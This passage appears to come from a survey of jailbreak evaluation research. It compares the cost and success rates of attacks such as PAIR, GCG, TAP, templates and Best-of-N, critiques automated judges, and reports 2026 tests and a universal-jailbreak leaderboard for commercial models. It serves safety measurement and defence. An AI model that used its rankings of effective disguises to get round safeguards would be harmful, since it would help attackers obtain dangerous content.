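On every model, templates needed the least computation to reach a 50% success rate. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR needed 1.7 times as much and GCG 17.5 times as much. However, the choice of 50% favours the templates. After all ten steps, PAIR had succeeded on 97% of requests to Qwen2.5-7B and the templates on 94%. On Qwen3-4B, the gap was wider, at 98% to 86%. An attacker who wants an answer to one request that the model keeps refusing might reasonably use PAIR despite the extra computation.

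The comparison disadvantages GCG more than the other two attacks. GCG normally runs for 500 steps, so a ten-step limit covers only the start of its search. Its 73% success rate on Qwen2.5-7B does not show what it could achieve with more computation.

The totals in the table also don't quite fit the formulas. The judge has 8 billion parameters, and the paper puts its average input at roughly 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, so one verdict would take at least 29 TFLOPs. That is more than the entire 22.8 TFLOPs reported for templates on Qwen2.5-7B. The appendix describes a much shorter input, with the request cut to 1,000 characters and the reply to 1,500, which would fit the totals better. This probably doesn't affect GCG's ranking, since its trial runs alone take so much compute, but it might affect the exact ratios.

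The judge was also given PAIR's rewritten prompt instead of the original request, so it could count a success after PAIR had drifted to a harmless subject. In one of the paper's examples, the original request was about downloading pirated files without getting caught. By the tenth step, the prompt was about sharing open-source software, and the judge marked an ordinary guide to doing so as unsafe. Errors like this make PAIR appear to succeed more often, and on a smaller budget, than it does. Templates are less prone to this drift because they mostly leave the request intact.

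### Effects of model size and training

Larger models seem much harder to break with GCG. From Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen2.5-7B, the number of operations needed for a 50% success rate rose 20-fold for GCG but only 2.8-fold for templates. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that model size gives strong protection against attacks that need many operations but little against those that need few.

Much of that difference comes from measuring the attacks by computation. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each GCG trial run takes about 14 times as much computation even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. The template attack uses much of its computation on the judge, whose size stays the same. Success rates are better evidence of resistance. After ten steps, the rate was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one for GCG, compared with 99% and 94% for templates. These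 rates support the same conclusion, but the contrast is smaller.

The results for Tulu 3 are easier to interpret because the versions from each training stage are the same size. The supervised version was the hardest to break with each of the three attacks. Later training halved the compute that templates needed to reach a 50% success rate, from 52.4 to 25.7 TFLOPs. PAIR's success rate after ten steps rose from 42% to 79%, and GCG's from 31% to 54%.

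Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest two causes. The preference data may have included few attacks, and the last training stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, may have made the model less likely to refuse. They didn't test either explanation, and they saw the pattern in only one family of models. It also appeared with JailbreakBench requests, though some of those come from HarmBench. A developer that tests only an early version of a model could therefore overestimate the safety of the released version.

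Safety training on Qwen3-4B raised the compute needed for PAIR from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs, but for templates only from 21.2 to 24.5. GCG may have become easier because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like GCG's strings. Against PAIR, the safety-trained model was easier to break than the original at small compute budgets and harder only at larger ones.

The average budget also hides subjects on which a model is easier to attack. With templates, the budget needed for a 50% success rate on the safety-trained model differed by a factor of about five between categories of harm. Requests about harassment needed some of the largest budgets, and requests about cybercrime some of the smallest.

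### Tokens and the cost of preparation

Commercial services charge by the token, so the cost of an attack depends on the length of its prompts and replies as well as their number. Fang and colleagues recorded the average tokens per request for the 30 attacks they had rebuilt. PAIR and GTA, an attack that uses game-theory scenarios over several turns, had high success rates but used far more tokens than most. ReNeLLM and two attacks that present the request in a formal structure had competitive success rates with far fewer tokens. Each attack kept its original settings, so these results don't show how the attacks would rank at an equal budget.

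The paper also compared attacks that use the target's replies with attacks that sample many independent variants. Across ten models, attacks with feedback had the highest average success rate of any group, at 60.3%. On GPT-4, from 2023, they succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 45.0% for sampling. On GPT-5.1, from 2025, sampling did better, at 50.9% compared with 26.8%, which seems to support simple repetition on newer models.

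The evidence for a general advantage of sampling is weak. The sampling group contained only five attacks, and two were versions of the method that interleaves two tasks, which scored 94% and 90% on GPT-5.1. The other three must have averaged about 23.5%, slightly less than the attacks with feedback. The effectiveness of the interleaving disguise explains the group's higher average better than sampling does.

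TAP never succeeded on GPT-5.1 in tests by Fang and colleagues, but it had a 50% success rate on GPT-5 in tests by He and colleagues. The tests differed in too many other ways to show how much safer GPT-5.1 is.

None of these measures includes the work of inventing an attack. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that looking up a ready-made jailbreak in a list would count as using no computation, however long someone had spent finding it. It argues that such prompts have limited value to an attacker because developers are likely to patch them in newer models. This is only partly true of the code-style templates, which work far less often on newer models but still succeeded on a third of requests to GPT-5.

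AI agents have made published attacks easier to implement. Fang and colleagues' system took an average of 28 minutes to turn a paper into a working program. In a sample of 12 attacks, it used 3.86 million tokens per attack, of which 3.24 million came from a cache of text it had already processed. Implementing attacks that build a single prompt took 4.41 million tokens on average, slightly more than the 3.98 million for attacks with feedback. Low-effort attacks still need less skill to invent and understand, but they may no longer be much easier to set up for someone with access to such a system.

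### Which cost to equalize

He and colleagues argue for using target calls as the common budget partly because of rate limits and the risk of a ban. They add that every attack on a commercial model has to make these calls and that anyone can count them, whereas the number of operations inside such a model is usually secret. They also object to adding all computation together, because an operation on the attacker's own computer doesn't put an account at risk.

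Ehghaghi and colleagues defend measuring an attack's budget in operations because the count doesn't depend on the hardware and covers gradient calculations and attacker models as well as target calls. With the right conversion rates, the count can be converted into energy, time or money. Counting only target calls treats a PAIR step and a template step as equal, although the PAIR step also runs the attacker model.

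Counting target calls and counting total computation can rank the same attacks in opposite orders. To reach a 60% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B with JailbreakBench requests, ReNeLLM needed a limit of only one target call, but it used 17.5 attacker-model calls on average because it kept rewriting a prompt until the prompt passed a filter. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls but used only 7.1 attacker-model calls on average. PAIR writes about one prompt per target call, so it would have made seven or eight target calls on average, for a total of about 15 calls to the two models, compared with 18.5 for ReNeLLM. If all the calls took similar computation, PAIR would use less computation than ReNeLLM despite making far more target calls.

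Gradient search can produce an even larger reversal. Tuning a GCG suffix on an open model takes a lot of computation, but sending it to a commercial model takes only one target call. If the budget counts only target calls, the attack appears to take no more effort than a one-shot rewording.

The better measure depends on which resource limits the attacker. Computation is more relevant for someone who runs an open model on their own computer, because they supply all of it and have no account that could be banned. A customer of a commercial service doesn't run the target model, so the number of calls to it and the price of tokens matter more. A larger target model adds to the customer's cost only if the provider charges more for it.

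Best-of-N compensates for its weak individual attempts with many target calls, which weakens the case for calling it cheap on a commercial service. A person or program also has to check the replies for a success. Fixed templates and one-shot rewordings need few calls and little checking, provided that they work within the first few attempts.

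## Checks on whether counted successes are real

Comparisons with human labels show that judges often mistake useless replies for harmful help, which inflates the success rates of some attacks more than others. Under a strict judge, translating requests into rare languages almost never counts as a success. Persuasion still does well, and plain repetition still works for many requests on a 2023 model.

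### How a count goes wrong

The simplest judge counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared this rule and several other automated judges with human raters. Five people rated 1,361 replies from 2023 models to prompts that used 17 jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored the replies an average of 0.48 higher than the people did.

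A reply that isn't a refusal can still contain nothing useful. Earlier researchers had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time on GPT-4, and had printed the start of what looked like instructions for a bomb. When Souly and colleagues repeated the attack, the full replies were mostly empty or incoherent and contained no usable information about explosives.

Other judges react to a reply's topic or tone. OpenAI's moderation tool flags hostile or dangerous-sounding text, which is different from text that helps someone do harm. Its scores were off by an average of 0.76 on replies that the human raters had found at least partly harmful. It underrated the jailbreaks overall, so a poor judge doesn't always inflate the success rate.

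False positives also add up over repeated attempts, as the probability models showed, and this happens even with a judge that recognises every refusal. Suppose a model never gives harmful help, and an attacker tries each request 50 times. The model plainly refuses 40 times and gives a harmless, off-topic answer the other ten. If the judge recognises every refusal but wrongly passes 3.9% of the off-topic answers, the chance of at least one false success is

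$$1-(1-0.039)^{10}\approx 33\%.$$

With 50 attempts per request, the judge's errors alone would make the attack appear to work on a third of requests. With 500 attempts and 100 off-topic answers, it would appear to work on 98%. If 30% of requests really broke within 50 attempts, the reported rate would be about 53%, because a third of the other 70% would also count. These figures assume that the judge's errors are independent. If it repeatedly misjudges the same kind of reply to the same few requests, the false successes are concentrated on those requests and the overall rate rises more slowly.

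### The StrongREJECT score

Souly and colleagues designed a judge that measures how useful a reply is. A language model decides whether the reply is a refusal, then rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing it is. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A reply rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness has rescaled ratings of 0.75 and 0.25, so it scores 0.5. A fluent reply with no specific content can also reach 0.5, by getting the top mark for one rating and the bottom mark for the other. Studies that require more than 0.5 for a success therefore exclude it.

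This judge scored replies only 0.01 higher than people did on average, but it could still give full marks to confident instructions that would fail in practice. The accompanying benchmark of 313 requests is limited to questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. This makes replies easy to check, but the benchmark doesn't test whether a jailbreak can extract knowledge that is hard to find.

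Most of the 37 jailbreaks that Souly and colleagues scored this way did poorly on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024 or earlier. The most effective were PAIR and persuasive rewriting. No single attack averaged more than 0.74 on any of the models, but taking the best of the 37 for each request gave averages of 0.95 to 0.99. Even under strict scoring, then, the models were vulnerable to someone who tries one attack after another.

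### How far to trust the judges

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of replies that people had already labelled. The StrongREJECT method agreed with the labels on 89.5% of the first set and 93.0% of the second. JADES, which splits a request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each, agreed most often, at 92.3% and 95.2%. It wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks in the first set and 3.9% in the second as successes. The example of 50 attempts uses the 3.9% figure.

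A judge can agree with human labels most of the time and still overcount successes. The second set contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, to eight attacks, including the past-tense one. None of the replies was a refusal, but people labeled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge agreed with 85.5% of the labels, but only 64.7% of the replies it counted as successes had been labeled successful.

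The ranking of the best judges is less certain. *JailMeter* (2026) reports 97.27% accuracy on the same 330 replies for its own method, which extracts the relevant parts of a reply before judging them. That method did worse than JADES in Mu's test, which ran it with a different underlying model.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reported much worse results than Mu, with four automated judges doing little better than chance. It tested them on 6,642 human-labelled replies from open models released in 2024 and 2025. A StrongREJECT judge had already marked every reply as harmful, which removed the obvious refusals that are easy to judge. This selection probably explains much of the difference. It also makes the test relevant to long attacks, whose success rates depend entirely on the replies that a judge flags.

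This problem affected Best-of-N most. In one of the study's examples, it had the highest success rate of the attacks before correction, but the lowest after each rate was multiplied by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as real. This correction can underestimate the success rate when a request has several flagged replies, because only one of them has to be real. If half of all flagged replies are real and the errors are independent, three flagged replies give an 87.5% chance of at least one true success. The study therefore recommends collecting several flagged replies before counting a request as broken.

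Using more judges is a weaker remedy, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously with each other but disagreed with the human labels. Bisconti and colleagues used a majority vote of three models for their poetry attack, and that vote is therefore less reliable than it sounds.

### Eight attacks under three judges

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can change how attacks rank. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B (2023), Vicuna 7B (2023) and Qwen3-8B (2025), using 50 AdvBench requests. The judges were phrase matching, a trained classifier, and the larger Qwen3-30B following the StrongREJECT instructions. The table averages the success rates over the three target models.

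| Attack | Phrase matching | Classifier | StrongREJECT instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewriting by the target model | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
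| Examples of compliance | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Unchanged request, one reply | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation ranked first under two judges and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that 31 were only translations of the request back into English. Such a reply contains no refusal phrase and repeats the dangerous topic, so a crude judge may count it as a success.

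Persuasion rose from seventh place to first, but its 52.7% may be unreliable. That figure averages 22% on Llama 2, 36% on Qwen3-8B and 100% on Vicuna, where all 50 requests received the highest possible score. Such uniform scores are surprising for a small 2023 model. Qwen3-30B also wrote the persuasive prompts that it later judged, and nobody had checked its verdicts in this experiment against independent human labels.

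The number of attempts allowed also changed the ranking. On Vicuna, the nested-fiction template succeeded on 32% of requests with one reply each, while rewriting reached 64% with up to 25 replies. When both could use at most five replies, nested fiction rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five separate searches to one, so the lower reply limit isn't the only explanation for its drop.

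Testing only one version of an attack can also make the attack look weaker than it is. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) counted a request as a success if at least one tested version of the attack worked on it. Across two families of attack and three models, this raised the success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points over the best single version. Some of that increase may be false, because each extra version gives the judge another chance to mistake a failure for a success.

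Nguyen and colleagues also sent each of the 50 requests to Llama 2 unchanged, 100 times, at a temperature of 0.8. With a single reply per request, all three judges had found no successes on this model. With 100 replies, the success rate was 100% by phrase matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the researchers read the replies and informally estimated the rate at about 42%, without written criteria. This estimate suggests that a substantial share of the requests succeeded through repetition alone, and that phrase matching overstated the success rate by more than a factor of two.

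### When two success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a comparison of success rates must meet two conditions. The rates must measure the same thing, which rules out comparing one attempt with the best of 392. Each rate must also validly measure what it is meant to measure, which depends on the requests and the judge.

Some benchmarks include requests that the model's usage policy doesn't clearly prohibit. One study concluded that the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially easy to jailbreak on political activities, where the success rate exceeded 80%. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the study's ten political requests against OpenAI's policy and found that answering would clearly have broken it for only one. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed.

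Their argument about judges uses a short formula. Let $\alpha$ be the true success rate, $t$ the share of real successes that the judge recognises and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly passes. For one reply per request, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{ASR}=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha).$$

Suppose half the attacks on each of two models really succeed ($\alpha=0.5$), and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. On model A, the judge recognises 76% of real successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures as successes, so the reported rate is 46%. On model B, it recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 30% of failures, so the reported rate is 60%. Model A looks safer only because the judge misses more of its successes and wrongly counts fewer of its failures.

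If a researcher has measured $t$ and $f$ on a sample of human-labelled replies, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

$$\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-f}{t-f}.$$

For model B, this gives $(0.60-0.30)/(0.90-0.30)=0.5$. Researchers must measure the errors separately for each model and attack, so Chouldechova and colleagues ask studies to report them that way. They cite a test on 2024 models in which one jailbreak, scored by a fixed rule, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude 3 Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a language model as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%, so Haiku appeared more vulnerable than Sonnet.

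### Whether jailbroken answers are any good

A judge may be able to tell that a model has complied but not whether its answer is right. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured correctness by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models (2024) to refuse mathematics or biology questions, then tried to get answers with eight attacks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024), they rewrote mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drugs, so that the model's safety training made it refuse.

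Rewriting a problem might itself make it harder. To control for this, the researchers also rewrote the problems around harmless but unusual subjects, such as unicorns, and kept only those that Claude still solved in that form.

The jailbreak tax is the share of accuracy that an attack costs:

$$\text{tax}=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}.$$

Here $A_0$ is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and $A_J$ is its accuracy on the questions it answered under attack. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR's tax was 91%, so only about 8% of the jailbroken answers were correct. Many-shot jailbreaking reduced accuracy only slightly, which shows the model could still solve the problems. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and TAP got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

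Larger Llama models did not lose less accuracy than smaller ones, and an attack's success rate did not predict how much accuracy the model lost. Some of the loss under PAIR may come from the attacker model changing the problem, although Nikolić and colleagues instructed it not to.

The loss is much smaller on newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, using harmless multiple-choice questions from five science benchmarks. They tried ten ways of asking for the answer, both with and without a jailbreak, and kept the best result in each case. The average loss was 33.1% of the original accuracy on Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% on Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting.

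| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biosecurity knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT Text (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory methods) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (planning gene cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

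Most of the remaining loss on Opus 4.6 comes from the cloning questions, which need several steps of reasoning. The loss on the other four benchmarks averages about 3.5%. When a version of Opus 4.6 worked as an agent on longer biology tasks, the loss was much larger, at 40% across nine jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues call that result preliminary, partly because they had to adapt jailbreaks written for single questions.

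The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers, which weaker models often failed to decode, and none was PAIR, the attack that caused the largest loss in the earlier study. Multiple-choice questions also limit how far accuracy can fall. With four options, guessing gets about 25% right, so a model that drops from 79% to guessing loses only about two-thirds of its accuracy, well short of 91%.

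Even in 2024, some attacks did not reduce the model's performance. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports a test of one jailbreak prompt on 20 harmless chemistry tasks, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly better with the prompt than without it. How much a jailbreak reduces performance therefore depends on the attack, the model and the task. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on such a reduction when they argue that a model is safe.

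Neither study of the jailbreak tax tested past-tense questions or Best-of-N. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy fell more when a jailbreak added more text (rank correlation 0.69), and that attacks without ciphers reduced accuracy only slightly on any model more capable than Haiku 4.5. A short, readable rewording would probably also reduce a current model's accuracy only slightly. But it might still produce a less useful answer by changing the request, for example from instructions to history.

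### Which earlier results hold up

The past-tense attack's measured success rate falls under stricter judging, but the attack still worked on about two-thirds of requests to GPT-4o according to the stricter of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's judges. The true rate may be lower, since in the set that Mu used, people confirmed only 22% of the non-refusals as successful jailbreaks. That set mixes eight attacks on a different model, so the 22% can't be used to correct the GPT-4o rate.

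The original Best-of-N results are more reliable than most because Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged replies by hand, though they counted partial help as success. Some later tests, such as those by He and colleagues and Feng and colleagues, relied on automated verdicts over 100 or 1,000 attempts, so their counts are more likely to include accumulated false positives. Ahmed and colleagues avoided this problem when they extracted novels from commercial systems, because they compared the output with the text of the books.

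The evidence for rewriting by the target model is weaker. Takemoto reported success rates above 80% on 2023 models. In the strict test by Nguyen and colleagues, however, a version of the method succeeded on 64% of requests to Vicuna, 4% to Qwen3-8B and none to Llama 2. The two studies also used different requests and target models, so stricter judging may not explain the whole drop.

Rankings of attacks are less certain than the finding that simple attacks can work. In the comparison by He and colleagues, Best-of-N beat TAP with 100 attempts and an automated judge, and false positives help Best-of-N most under those conditions. Ding and colleagues reported success rates for 2025 models from single tries, so repeated attempts can't have inflated them, but GPT-4o's scoring of the replies still needs to be checked against human labels.

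## Tests of current commercial models

Many of the models in the experiments described so far have since been replaced. Tests from 2026 show that simple attacks still work on some current commercial models, but success rates vary by developer, subject and attack. Three Anthropic models resisted most attacks, and familiar disguises such as ciphers almost never worked on the two models tested with them. Combinations of disguises reliably drew dangerous help from a Google model and a SpaceXAI model, at an estimated cost of $100 to $600 for most subjects.

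### Three Anthropic models

For *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco sent 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The requests covered ten categories, from fraud and malware to child abuse, and included milder subjects such as medical advice and trademark misuse. An open model without refusal training wrote the attack prompts, so it never refused to write them.

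A scoring model flagged likely successes during each attack. Five models from five developers then reviewed the flagged replies, and Franco counted a success only if at least four judged the reply harmful. The panel rejected many flagged replies, confirming only 15.5% of those from PAIR attacks on Opus 4.8. One judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20% of all the replies it reviewed, while the other four confirmed 58% to 67%, so a success usually required those four to agree. The panel didn't review replies that the scoring model had missed, so the true success rates could be higher.

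| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Iterative rewriting (PAIR) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Static disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The PAIR runs covered a different subset of the requests for each model, so the two PAIR rates are not directly comparable.

Tree search was the most effective attack on all three models, though persuasion was nearly as effective on Fable 5.1. In one passage, the paper calls persuasion the most effective attack on Fable 5.1, but it ranks second in the results table.

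The tests used only one persuasive rewording per request, whereas the original persuasion attack allowed ten trials. Ten attempts per request on Fable 5.1 could have succeeded on between 7.63% and about 55% of requests, depending on how the chance of success varies from request to request.

Slightly more than half of the successful tree searches on each Fable model succeeded in the first of three rounds. These shares are approximate because the counts behind them don't match the main results. If the tests used the standard version of TAP, the attacker model had not yet received any replies in that round, so the early successes came from trying several rewordings, not from adapting to the target model's refusals. A low-effort attacker who tried a handful of varied rewordings might therefore have a considerably higher success rate on Fable 5 than the 0.42% for a single persuasive rewording.

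The models also had different weak points, as the success rates for some of the categories show.

| Category and attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety, tree search | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |
| Cybersecurity, tree search | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Crime and economic harm, tree search | 11.5% | 2.9% | 11.3% |
| Crime and economic harm, persuasion | 4.9% | 0.5% | 15.7% |

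Within these categories, attacks succeeded much more often on some subjects, which a developer looking only at the overall rate would miss. With persuasion and tree search combined, 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation succeeded on Fable 5.1. For developing software exploits, 21.9% succeeded on Opus 4.8 and none on either Fable model.

### Requests that got no answer

The models often returned empty replies. Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of the persuasion and tree-search attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. An empty reply can't be harmful, so Franco also calculated success rates using only the non-empty replies.

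| Attack and attempts counted | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Tree search, answered only | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, all | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Persuasion, answered only | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

When only answered attempts are counted, tree search worked about as often on Fable 5 as on Opus 4.8, but the differences between the models under persuasion remained. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against persuasion was real, while its advantage against tree search came mostly from declining to engage.

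This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because the three models answered different sets of prompts. If Fable 5 returned empty replies to the most dangerous prompts, the ones it did answer were milder than those Opus 4.8 answered. The rate over all attempts is also the better measure of risk to the public, since an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply.

The empty replies in Franco's test may not have come from refusal training. In July 2026, Timm, Struppek and colleagues sent plain requests about weapons and hacking to Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface, which blocked every request before the model generated any text (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). If a similar block caused many of the empty replies, Fable 5's low success rates partly reflect a safeguard outside the model. The near-zero cybersecurity rates on both Fable models would fit that explanation.

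### How firm the ranking is

Persuasion's success rate rose 18-fold from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the study's most striking result, but the two models were tested with different attacker models. A version of Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a version of the newer Qwen3.8-27B wrote those for Fable 5.1. Franco argues that a stronger attacker model should have helped both attacks about equally, whereas tree search's success rate less than doubled.

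A comparison by He and colleagues weakens that argument. When they changed the attacker model, one attack gained 21 percentage points and TAP gained fewer than three. A one-shot attack may depend more on the quality of its attacker model because it can't recover from a poor first prompt. Franco accepts the direction of the change but considers its size uncertain. He did not run the newer attacker model against Fable 5.

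The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. When all five had to agree, the combined rate for persuasion and tree search was 4.1% on Fable 5.1, 1.4% on Opus 4.8 and 0.8% on Fable 5. When one judge was enough, the rate was slightly higher on Opus 4.8 (10.4%) than on Fable 5.1 (9.9%). Fable 5 had the lowest rate under every rule.

Franco also read a small sample of replies to persuasion that all five judges had called harmful. About a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content. A judge that reads only the first lines would count these as failed attacks.

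### Why static disguises failed

The six static disguises in Franco's test included encodings, ciphers, splitting the request into pieces and well-known role-play. They succeeded in 97 of nearly 94,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. But in the comparison by He and colleagues, fixed code-style templates and standard encodings each succeeded on about 90% of requests to models from 2024 and 2025.

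Part of the gap comes from measurement. Franco reports rates per attempt, while He and colleagues report them per request, and Franco's panel was stricter than their single judge. Franco also tested no equivalent of the code-style templates. But these differences are unlikely to explain a drop from about 90% to under 0.2%. Developers have had years to train models on encodings and role-play that anyone can find online, and the code-style templates had already become much less effective on GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

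Newer models vary in their resistance, however. The *AI Security Leaderboard* tested combinations of fixed disguises on several commercial models in the summer of 2026. None worked reliably on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, which agrees with Franco's result, but hundreds worked on models from two other developers.

### The search for a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, launched the leaderboard in July 2026. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, for instance by placing it inside a fictional document. The others add elements such as a false claim of authority, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The building blocks can form more than 100 million combinations.

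A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500. The combinations don't change in response to the target model's replies, so someone who has a working one can reuse it with little effort. Finding one takes more effort because it involves checking the replies.

Timm and colleagues called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, or cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. They tested those that worked on at least half of these on 24 new requests, then tested the ones that passed that round on all 72.

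Three automated checks scored whether a reply complied, stayed on the subject and contained enough of the harmful details. On 600 replies that people had labelled, the combined checks wrongly passed 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the successful ones, so they were more likely to undercount jailbreaks than to overcount them. Nobody tested whether the instructions in the replies would work in practice.

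| Target model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found |

The earlier models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did not adapt the combinations to any particular model, so the advantage came from general knowledge of which disguises tend to work. Acquiring that knowledge takes effort, even though the attacks themselves take little effort to use.

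A result of zero in 1,000 random combinations is compatible, at 95% confidence, with as many as about 300,000 universal jailbreaks among 100 million combinations. The test also left out attacks that adapt to replies. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team that spent two years testing models with developers, including GPT-5 (2025), found universal jailbreaks in every leading model it examined, though finding them became much harder as safeguards improved.

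### How the leaderboard calculates a price

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The figure was $24 for cyber requests alone, according to FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

An average of this kind can mislead, because an attacker needs only one jailbreak and many of those found may be variations on the same idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate what someone would spend before finding and confirming a first universal jailbreak:

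$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\left[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\right]\cdot\frac{V}{\sum_v w_v}\cdot r.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of one attempt. The attacker tries each candidate on $K_1=8$ requests and continues to $K=103$ only if it passes this screen. The share of candidates that pass the screen is $\bar s$. $V$ is the number of candidates, and $w_v$ is the probability that candidate $v$ passes both the screen and the longer test. The factor $r \ge 1$ raises the price when the successful candidates resemble one another.

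Suppose an attempt costs two cents, 10% of candidates pass the screen and one in 50 passes both tests. Each candidate then takes $8+0.1\times 95=17.5$ attempts on average, which costs 35 cents. The attacker expects to test 50 candidates, for a total of $17.50. If $r$ is 2, the estimate doubles to $35.

| Target model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
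| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none found | none found | none found | none found | none found |

The price for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 is $206 by this method and $24 by the other, so a quoted price means little unless the method is stated. Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software and exclude the time needed to build it. The resulting prices are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

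Where the search found no universal jailbreak, the report gives a price of more than $14,200, and it bases its claim that costs vary over a hundredfold on that figure. The figure is less reliable than the others because it is identical for four models with different prices and stays the same when the attacker skips the screen. By the formula, skipping the screen should make a hopeless candidate about 13 times as expensive to reject, because it would take 103 attempts instead of eight. The failure to find any universal jailbreak is better evidence of the two models' strength than the dollar figure.

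### Plain repetition and blocked requests

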